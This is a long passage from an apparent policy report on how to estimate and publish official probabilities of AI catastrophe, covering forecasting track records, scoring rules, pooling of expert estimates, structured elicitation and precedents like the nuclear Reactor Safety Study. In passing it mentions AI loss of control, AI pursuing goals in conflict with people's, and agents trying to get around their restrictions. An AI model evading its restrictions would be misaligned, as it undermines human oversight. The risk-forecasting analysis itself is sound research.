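Most estimates of risk come from past cases. An insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, such as those in the same city. Statisticians call that group a reference class. Choosing a different group might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. The choice matters more in politics. No country had left the euro when Greece seemed about to do so in 2015, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

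People who estimate the risk of extinction from AI have compared it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the central uncertainties are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it, and that nobody can learn the answer to either from these cases.

They accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, so the evidence could improve. Incidents like those at OpenAI in 2026 might one day form a series of small losses of control that forecasters could extrapolate from, as astronomers do with small asteroid impacts. But extrapolation can go badly wrong even with thousands of cases. In the terrorism study that titotal used, the slope of the fitted line varied between 1.5 and 3 over 50 years, and a slight downward bend in the line would make the probability of extinction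 at least a thousand times lower. A line fitted to deaths from AI would be based on far fewer cases, and it would describe today's systems, whereas people mostly fear later ones.

A reliable theory would let people estimate the odds without past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Sherlock Holmes, who puts the odds of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain. Even if they are right, their estimates only help predict when such AI might arrive, not whether people could control it.

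The only remaining check is the forecaster's record, but skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. Few people would believe an excellent election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor also object, more surprisingly, that nobody can tell from past scores whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks.

### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

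Their argument for this is a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G each predict a long series of events whose true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1. F knows the true probability of each event and states it. G also knows it but never states a probability below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. An evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts from each with the logarithmic score, or about a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure that F's total score would be better than G's.

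These figures are rough orders of magnitude, and they assume that F and G forecast different events. F can therefore score worse than G simply because its events were harder to predict, and it takes an enormous number of forecasts for that luck to average out. But forecasting tournaments usually ask everyone the same questions. Narayanan and Kapoor do not work out that case, so the calculation below is original to this report.

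The logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster by −ln(q), where q is the probability they gave to what happened. F and G get identical penalties on 99% of the events they both forecast. Their penalties can differ only on events with a true probability below 1%.

If an event has a true probability of 0.5%, F's penalty is smaller than G's by about 0.0015 on average. There is a 99.5% chance that the event doesn't happen, in which case F's penalty is smaller by ln(0.995/0.99), or about 0.005. If the event does happen, F's penalty is larger by ln(0.01/0.005), or about 0.69.

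Now let ε stand for G's floor of 0.01 and p for the true probability. Averaged over all the events, including those on which the two agree, F's gain per forecast is approximately

∫₀^ε [p ln(p/ε) + ε − p] dp = ε²/4 = 0.000025

and the variance of that gain is approximately

∫₀^ε p [ln(p/ε)]² dp = ε²/4 = 0.000025

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, or 0.005, which is 200 times the average gain. After N forecasts, F's expected lead is 0.000025 × N, with a standard deviation of 0.005 × √N. F has a 95% chance of being ahead once the expected lead reaches 1.645 standard deviations:

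0.000025 × N = 1.645 × 0.005 × √N

This gives √N = 329, so N is about 108,000, roughly a thousandth of the original figure. The same method gives an N of about 81,000 for the Brier score.

About 1,080 of the 108,000 events have a true probability below 1%. Their average probability is 0.5%, so about five of them happen. With so few, the bell curve used to get the 1.645 is only an approximation, and a calculation that counts the rare events one by one gives a total closer to 140,000.

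The other 99% of the forecasts are useless for this purpose, and an evaluator could leave them out. A test of whether someone exaggerates rare risks would then need between 1,000 and 1,500 questions about rare events, which is a lot of work but not impossible. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to write and resolve forecasting questions at scale, on more varied subjects than the weather and share prices that earlier systems relied on. Large exaggerations take fewer questions to detect. If a forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance and the forecasts are right, there is only about a 5% chance that none of the events happens.

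Nobody can find 300 independent AI catastrophes to forecast. If a panel announced a 1% risk every year, it would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to give equally strong evidence that the estimate was too high, and the AI systems of the last year would have little in common with those of the first. Forecasting many different AI disasters wouldn't help much either, because most of them depend on the same few facts, such as how capable the systems become and how well people can control them. No one could check a forecast of extinction after it came true.

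A panel could still learn something about its members by testing them on other rare events. titotal imagines a man who knows little about volcanoes and, out of modesty, puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his is about 700 times too high. A scientist who overestimates the risk from volcanoes in this way may well do the same with AI. But someone who passed the test could still be wrong about AI, because skill at estimating other risks may not carry over.

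Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero to an event that happens receives an infinite penalty, so they think a rational forecaster with a wide range of estimates will report the higher end. But the report with the best expected score is the average of those estimates. Someone who finds 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally believable should say 2.8%, which looks high only because most of the average comes from the 10%. A cost-benefit calculation needs the same figure.

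### How well forecasters have predicted AI

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews its 2022 tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts on various risks answered 172 questions. By September 2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to four AI results that later occurred.

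| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies other than AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times the amount actually captured. The four AI results are also less independent than they look, because the unexpected speed at which language models improved could explain all of them.

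When the Forecasting Research Institute compared individual participants, the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. Worried participants have so far been about as accurate as unworried ones, although luck has a large effect on scores from 38 questions and could be hiding a real link between accuracy and risk estimates. The superforecasters were more surprised by AI progress and had also given lower odds of an AI catastrophe, but this does not show that they underestimated the danger.

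Individual participants also failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur. Such scores can be misleading, because a rule that always predicts no change would do well every year until a catastrophe happened.

The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and they too have mostly expected AI to progress more slowly than it has. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert put a 60% chance on AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, a panel member, had given a 7% chance of this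 happening by the end of 2027. Todd had also predicted that the best AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast, but AI reached 53% a year before then.

An early solution does not show that the forecast of 60% by 2040 was wrong, and events with a 7% chance do sometimes happen. Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence than any single miss. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that both the systems and the humans have underestimated AI progress every year. If good forecasters can be so consistently wrong about AI progress, their skill on other subjects is weak evidence that they are right about AI's dangers.

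People who follow AI closely have done better, at least over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, three-quarters of whom gave at least a 10% chance that human-level AI would have extremely bad results, such as extinction. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were less accurate about AI's effects. They expected three leading companies to reach combined annual revenue of $16 billion, about half the true figure, and more than three times the actual level of public concern about technology.

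One of their questions was closely related to mass-casualty misuse. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from its models from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and it did. But the rating concerns what a model could help someone do, so forecasters can misjudge it without misjudging the chance of an actual attack. Todd points out that most of the forecasters who underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve were right that it would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

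### How long an official figure would last

Forecasts of AI can also become outdated before the next annual report. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its timelines. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a large, deliberate slowdown. Before that, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Another forecasting group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

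Other forecasters have moved much less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, in a survey from April and May 2026, experts rated AI's likely impact by 2040 at an average of 8.06 on a ten-point scale, up from 7.86 nine months earlier. Their median date for artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms most professionals at almost all non-physical work at a reasonable cost, was 2050. The definitions differ, but an intergovernmental panel that relied on these experts in the spring would have published a very different figure from one that relied on the AI Futures Project in the autumn.

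In an invented example, a panel puts the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at 30%. It thinks such AI would bring a 10% risk of catastrophe by 2035, with almost no risk otherwise, so its overall estimate is about 3%. If new evidence raises the 30% to 80%, the overall estimate rises to about 8%, even though nobody on the panel has changed their mind about how dangerous such AI would be. A government could go from rejecting an expensive rule to adopting it within a month in response.

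A probability for 2100 would be steadier, because most forecasters expect such AI well before then, but it would be less useful to a government deciding what to do now. The change would not have affected the 10% either, and a panel could publish it as a conditional probability. Governments could then combine it with the latest forecasts of when the technology will arrive.

A good forecast may be revised often, because a probability should change when the evidence does. But the revisions should not be predictable. If forecasters expect to raise their estimate next year, they should raise it now. Small probabilities should also rarely become large. Of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 2%, at most one in ten should ever reach 20%. If more did, and a fifth of those happened as forecast, more than 2% of the original events would happen. An evaluator could use this limit to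 check forecasts before knowing any outcomes, although a panel that publishes only a handful of figures would take many years to provide enough of them.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

Forecasters can be rewarded for accuracy before the outcome is known. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed dividing good forecasters into two groups and paying each person according to how close they come to the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to work hard and report honestly, the best way to predict them is to do the same. The organisers of the 2022 tournament used this method for questions about the distant future.

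To test reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including oil prices and Covid cases. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, a second competed for prizes for matching a group of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third had only a random chance of a prize. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. On a second measure, which used participants' whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than rewarding accuracy directly.

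The results are encouraging for questions where people can find good evidence. But the method rewards forecasters for agreeing, and they can agree on the wrong answer. In August 2020, two separate teams of experienced forecasters used it to predict how 13 policies would affect American deaths from Covid. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order. But their combined median forecast for deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, and the actual number had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September that year.

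Karger and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters could settle on the same answer without doing the work. If three people win a prize for giving the same estimate of pandemic deaths over the next century, they can all say zero, and none of them gains by changing their answer alone. The researchers show that this problem disappears if everyone knows that at least one person will do the work and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer. The second condition is doubtful for AI catastrophe, because experts who have studied the question for years still disagree widely. After the Covid tournament, seven of the 19 forecasters who answered a survey said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs, though the differences were small on average.

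Secret information is a particular problem with AI. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't know has a reason to ignore it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to address this. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the information, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. That works for an obscure article in a foreign language, but not for test results that an AI company keeps to itself, because if one outsider can't see them, the other 49 probably can't either.

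Asking people to predict opinions also makes it easy to misreport the answer. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises a question in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel that asked what percentage of members would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The institute reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. But members could all be certain that 20% of them would choose "rapid", and therefore that most would not, and the institute would still report a 20% probability of rapid progress.

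In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock think the method is worth using for existential risks even if it improves forecasts only modestly and only for the next one to five years. Over that period, evaluators could at least check some forecasts against what happened, including forecasts of smaller events that might precede a catastrophe.

An official figure would make reciprocal scoring less useful, because forecasters would expect one another to start from it. If the panel published 3%, a forecaster trying to match the other team would have good reason to say something near 3%, whatever they believed. The panel could avoid this the first time by collecting forecasts before publishing, but it would face the problem each time it updated the figure.

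## Turning estimates that differ a thousandfold into one official figure

A panel could decide that a probability nobody can check is still worth publishing if it faithfully reports what experts believe. The panel would then have to combine estimates that are often a thousand times apart. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists public estimates of the chance of "doom" from AI, ranging from below 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety. Bengio's estimate is 20%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives newer figures from people at AI companies. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

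These people were not all answering the same question, and they are self-selected, since each was willing to announce a number. A survey gives everyone the same question and can reduce the self-selection.

### What the surveys found

The oldest of the four main surveys is the 2022 forecasting tournament, which closed a month before the release of ChatGPT. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers that 2,778 AI researchers gave in October 2023. AI Impacts, which ran that survey, repeated it in 2024 but had not published the results a year later. Saeri and colleagues questioned their 272 experts between September and November 2025 in a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The newest figures, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, come from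 the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its standing panel in May and June 2026.

| Survey | Who answered | Event | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | The same | Median 0.38% |
| Researcher survey, 2023 | AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, at any time | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
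| Delphi study, 2025 | AI risk specialists | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| Standing panel, 2026 | AI experts | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

The typical answers leave out most of the disagreement. The middle half of the tournament's AI experts gave answers between 0.25% and 12%. Seven of the 163 people who answered the question, most of them superforecasters, put the chance at exactly zero. Among the rest, the middle 90% of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

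The experts' median is uncertain because only a few dozen took part. Grace and colleagues give it a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10%, which estimates where the median of a larger group of similar experts would fall. Readers could easily mistake this interval for the spread of opinion, which was much wider.

The 2026 figures depend heavily on how fast AI advances. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert's probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was 0.08% in the slow scenario and 1% in the rapid one. To get an overall figure, a panel would also need the probability of each scenario.

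The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of this by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster at 70%. In 2022, superforecasters had put the probability of extinction from AI at about one-eighth of the AI experts' figure, but apparently not because they thought AI was harmless in general. The two groups may disagree mostly about how far a disaster would spread before people stopped it.

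### The Delphi study's high numbers

Saeri and colleagues report that experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies take no new measures. The two kinds closest to this report's subject are weapons and cyberattacks, at 21%, and AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's, at about 17%. If governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the experts expected these chances to fall to 12% and 9%.

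The experts could count a million deaths, a $100 billion loss, or intangible harm such as a global collapse of democracy as a catastrophe, so a government that took the word to mean mass death would misunderstand these figures. This broad definition helps explain why the experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of catastrophe. A government also cannot add up the probabilities for each category. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but these risks overlap, and Saeri and colleagues say they did not assess the combined probability.

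The answer format may also have raised the estimates. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea what to expect might spread the points evenly, giving catastrophe 20%, which is close to the highest averages in the study. An expert who thought the chance was one in ten thousand would have had to give catastrophe just 0.01 points.

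The standing panel's answers give a rough check on the Delphi estimates. Its experts put the chance of the smaller event, with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, at no more than one in four by 2031. The Delphi experts gave nearly the same probability to a catastrophe from a single category of risk by 2030, with a death threshold 20,000 times as high. Intangible harms could account for some of the difference. So could the use of means, because a few very high estimates can raise a mean.

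Saeri and colleagues reply that their results are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms. They also point out that the 2022 tournament's much lower figures for 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, were for disasters that would kill about 800 million people. Both points are fair, but a tenfold difference is often large enough to change whether a rule is worth its cost.

### Who answers, and which question

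The choice of whom to survey can move a median further than any pooling rule. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who chose to attend a Harvard talk on the subject. Before the talk, their median answer to a version of the AI Impacts question was about 50%, compared with the researchers' 5%. Among 59 people at a 2026 conference for those who work on existential risk, the median was 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100.

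Less obvious selection can occur among people everyone would call experts. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the Delphi study, the researchers could track invitations to 826 people, 20% of whom completed the study. Other participants nominated themselves, and all participants rated the severity only of risks within their own specialism. Someone who has spent years studying AI-enabled weapons probably knows more about them than others do, but probably also chose the subject because it seemed dangerous.

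AI Impacts tried harder to avoid this problem. It wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues, offered to pay them, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Still, only 15% took part. Grace defends the results in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The best evidence there is that respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so the headline figure was not produced by enthusiasts for AI safety.

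It is harder to rule out that sceptics were less likely to respond. On a question that nearly all respondents answered, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, and 42% gave less. If these sceptics were less than about 72% as likely to respond as the others, the median among everyone invited would be below 5%. A gap of that size is possible, since women took part at only 66% of the overall rate. But AI Impacts found that researchers who had studied in Asia were less likely to respond and gave higher estimates of the risk, so the bias could run the other way.

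Question wording affects estimates even when the sample is the same. Grace and colleagues gave random groups of researchers different versions of the extinction question. The median estimate was 5% in the group asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and 10% in the group asked how likely humans' inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely.

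In the first group, 47% of people gave at least a 10% chance, and in the second, 51% did. Because respondents favour round numbers, this small shift was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. If a panel reported only the two medians, the risk would appear to have doubled, although the share of people giving at least a 10% chance differed by only four points.

Other wording effects in the survey were larger. Researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, and the same chance of being able to do every job by 2116. The two dates should be close, since a job is made up of tasks.

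### Three pooling rules

Suppose a panel has settled the question and chosen five experts, who put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The panel could take the arithmetic mean or the median. It could also take the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. This rule multiplies the n experts' odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

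o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and p = o / (1 + o)

The table shows the three results, and how they change if one expert misses the meeting.

| Pooling rule | All five experts | Without the 50% expert | Without the 0.01% expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 12.2% | 2.8% | 15.3% |
| Median | 1% | 0.55% | 5.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% |

If a safety rule were worth its cost only if the risk exceeded 4%, a government would adopt it using the mean of all five estimates and reject it using either of the other figures. Without the expert who estimated 50%, it would reject the rule using any of the three. The choice of members can matter as much as the choice of formula, and a critic could attack either.

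The argument for the arithmetic mean is the same as when one forecaster has several equally believable estimates. The mean also keeps a set of probabilities consistent. Suppose three experts estimate the probabilities of loss of control and mass-casualty misuse, and assume for simplicity that at most one of the two catastrophes will happen. The first expert gives 8% and 1%, the second gives 1% and 8%, and the third gives 1% and 1%. The median is 1% for each catastrophe but 9% for either one happening. A panel that published all three medians would contradict itself, because the two separate probabilities add up to only 2%. The means are 3.3%, 3.3% and 6.7%, which add up apart from rounding.

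The drawback of the mean is that the highest estimates largely determine it. In the first example, the expert who estimated 50% contributes 10 of the mean's 12.2 percentage points. If the most sceptical expert lowered their estimate from one in ten thousand to one in a billion, the mean would barely change.

Using the median protects against exaggeration, because an expert who wants strict rules can't raise it much by saying 90% instead of 50%. This matters when governments care about the result. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that, on the 38 tournament questions with known answers, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. But the medians did not beat a simple extrapolation of current trends, and most of the questions were about much more ordinary events than extinction.

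A more technical advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that, when experts agree on the strength of new evidence, the panel gets the same figure whether it updates before or after pooling. Suppose the five experts learn of an incident that they all consider three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each should triple their odds. With the arithmetic mean, the panel gets 20.7% if it pools the new estimates, but 29.5% if it triples the odds of its old pooled figure. With the geometric mean of odds, it gets 3.0% either way. A panel that updates its figure between reports would have reason to want this consistency.

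But a single expert can make the pooled figure zero by answering zero, because the product of the odds is then zero. The seven zeros in the 2022 tournament would have had this effect unless the organisers dropped or changed them. Tiny answers can also lower the figure sharply. If the sceptic in the example moved from one in ten thousand to one in a billion, the pooled figure would fall from 1% to 0.1%, although hardly anyone can tell those two beliefs apart.

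The best rule depends partly on why the experts disagree. If they have much the same view of the world and differ because of random error, the median or the geometric mean of odds should remove some of that error. If they hold rival theories of how AI will develop, the arithmetic mean better reflects the chance that the alarming theory is right.

AI experts seem closer to the second case. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion in the tournament did not materially change the forecasts of either the specialists or the superforecasters, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. That favours the mean for a cost-benefit calculation, but only if the panel can defend weighting each theory by its share of the members, given that inviting more supporters of a theory doesn't make it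 more probable.

A larger sample would not solve this either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 models from 33 developers using the AI Impacts question. Developers train these models on much of the same text, which probably includes earlier surveys, so the answers are not 241 independent opinions. Human experts can have the same problem. The tournament's organisers gave participants a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%.

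### A figure that nobody holds

None of the five experts believes the risk is 12.2%. If half of a panel said 0.1% and the other half said 20%, the mean would be about 10%, and every member would think it badly wrong.

Despite this objection, a minister who trusts both halves of the panel equally still has good reason to act on 10%, just as a driver with two equally reliable weather forecasts might reasonably plan for something between them. The difficulty comes when the panel writes "we judge" and so presents 10% as its own judgment. It could give reasons for 0.1% and reasons for 20%, but its only reason for 10% would be the formula.

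The panel could avoid part of the problem by calling the figure a summary of its members' estimates and publishing the spread of individual estimates beside it. It should also choose the pooling rule before it sees the estimates, because members who already know that one formula gives 1% and another gives 12% will find it hard to discuss the mathematics without thinking about how each figure would affect policy.

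### Structured elicitation

Surveys usually count every answer equally, even one given after ten seconds' thought. In structured expert elicitation, by contrast, experts receive training, follow a fixed procedure and sometimes take a test.

The best-known test comes from the mathematician Roger Cooke. Along with the questions of interest, experts answer test questions, often ten or more, to which only the organisers know the answers. For each test question, the expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. A well-calibrated expert's range should contain the truth about nine times in ten. If the truth falls outside the range on six of ten questions, the expert was either overconfident or very unlucky, since a well-calibrated person would do that badly only about once in 7,000 tests.

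Cooke's method multiplies this calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, so an expert can't score well by always giving very wide ones. Experts whose calibration is too poor get a weight of zero, and the pooled answer is a weighted average of the rest. Cooke and Abigail Colson later re-examined past studies, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the others to check them. The weighted averages did better than equally weighted ones in most cases.

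The weights could greatly change an AI figure. With equal weights for the experts who passed the test, the pooled figure would be 0.55% if only those who said 0.1% and 1% passed, and 30% if only those who said 10% and 50% did. A panel could keep individual scores anonymous, as is common in such studies, but it would still have to tell some eminent members that their estimates had been given zero weight.

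The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is a gentler method. Experts first research the question and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. A facilitator then shows them everyone's answers without names and leads a discussion, in which they share evidence and resolve differences in how they interpreted the question. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers pool these, usually with equal weights. The experts don't have to agree, which reduces the pressure to follow the most senior person.

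For AI, the discussion would probably help most with definitions. If two experts' estimates differ a hundredfold because one means extinction and the other means a million deaths, an hour of talk could remove the difference. It is unlikely to resolve a disagreement that remained after four months in the tournament. A 2023 follow-up brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI, and after two months the groups were still far apart.

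### How the IPCC used expert judgement on ice sheets

Climate scientists have already put a structured elicitation into an intergovernmental report. Computer models do not reliably capture how fast the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets could break up. The glaciologist Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall, a specialist in expert judgement, published a first elicitation on the question in 2013. In 2019 they and their colleagues published a second, which pooled estimates from 22 specialists, weighted with Cooke's method. For a world 5°C warmer, the pooled median was 51 centimetres of sea-level rise from the ice sheets by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 178 centimetres.

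The IPCC kept these judgements separate from its main projection. For very high emissions, its sixth assessment gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, with medium confidence, based on processes that scientists could model reasonably well. A second range, labelled low confidence, reached 1.6 metres and drew on the elicitation and on a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse. The summary for policymakers added that the IPCC could not rule out a rise approaching two metres.

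A city planning an ordinary sea wall could use the first range, and the designers of a coastal nuclear power station could plan for the second. Governments got a number for the tail risk, with a clear warning about its quality.

An AI panel could copy the low-confidence label, but it has no equivalent of the first range. Its low-confidence figure would be the only one, so readers would be more likely to treat it as the panel's main finding. Ice-sheet experts also had decades of satellite measurements, and the laws of physics limit how fast ice can melt. The IPCC still rated the result low confidence, so an AI panel could hardly give its own elicitation a higher rating.

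### What to ask AI experts in a test

Organisers can test ice-sheet specialists on measured changes in ice, which are closely related to what the specialists have to predict. Good test questions for AI experts would need answers that the organisers can obtain and the experts can't look up. The questions should also require the kind of judgement needed to forecast a catastrophe.

Developers could supply some of the questions from unpublished trials. An organiser might ask what share of novices completed a difficult laboratory task with a model's help, or how often a new agent tried to get around its restrictions. Members with inside knowledge would have to skip those questions.

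A panel could also test its members on questions that will soon have answers. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The panel could ask its members for ranges on questions like this and score them within a year or so.

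Cooke's format is designed for quantities such as centimetres of sea level and would need changing to handle the catastrophe itself. An expert who sees a 2% chance that AI will kill a million people by 2040 could still give a high value of a few thousand deaths, because the high value is the 95% point and the catastrophe lies beyond it. The organisers would have to ask directly for the chance of more than a million deaths, or for a death toll with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being too low.

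The larger doubt is whether the test would identify the people who are better at forecasting extinction. As with any forecasting record, skill at predicting cybercrime losses may not carry over. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's short-run questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. Weights based on those scores would have counted the two groups about equally and put the average of their medians for extinction at roughly 1.7%, a figure neither group would accept.

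## When official bodies have published odds of disaster

American nuclear regulators, Japanese seismologists, two space agencies and the British government have all published odds of disasters, so a panel that settled on a pooling rule and published the result would have precedents. The evidence behind these earlier odds ranged from excellent to very weak, and some of the bodies were more open than others about its quality.

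### Reactors and meteors

By 1975, American power reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without melting their fuel. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both regulated and promoted nuclear power, therefore had no accidents from which to calculate the odds of one. *WASH-1400* (Bartel 2016), a history published by the commission's successor, describes the commission's earlier attempts to estimate them. In the 1950s, some experts refused to give a number because that would suggest the odds could be estimated. In 1965, a contractor put the chance of a catastrophic accident between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion a year. At the lower probability, a reactor would run for an average of about 700,000 times the age of the universe before such an accident.

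The commission didn't believe these figures and left the 1965 work unpublished. When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see it in 1970, the commission refused and promised a new study instead. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the new study, and about 60 people worked on it over three years, mostly at the commission's headquarters.

Rasmussen's team made up for the lack of accident data by splitting each possible accident into smaller failures. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or doesn't. A fault tree starts with the failure of a safety system and works back to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Engineers had data on many of the parts, so they could estimate the odds of a sequence that nobody had seen.

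Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and that the fuel melts only if two emergency pumps then fail. If each pump fails one time in 100, independently, both fail one time in 10,000. But suppose a tenth of each pump's failures come from a maintenance mistake that disables both, an easily missed problem that engineers call a common-cause failure. Then both pumps fail about one time in 900, and a meltdown is about 11 times as likely.

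The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year and estimated that most melts would kill nobody. For 100 reactors, it put the chance of an accident killing at least 1,000 people at one in a million per year. This was also the chance, according to the summary, of a meteor killing 1,000 people in an American population center. The summary gave the probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction.

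The comparison with a meteor counted only deaths soon after the accident. Another table in the summary described a worse accident, with a chance of one in a million per reactor per year. It would cause about 170 extra cancers a year, most of them over a few decades, which could easily come to more than 1,000 cases, many of them fatal. With 100 reactors, the chance of such an accident is one in 10,000 a year, a hundred times the chance of the meteor. Readers who remembered only the meteor would have thought reactors much safer than the study's numbers supported.

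### What the reviewers rejected and what held up

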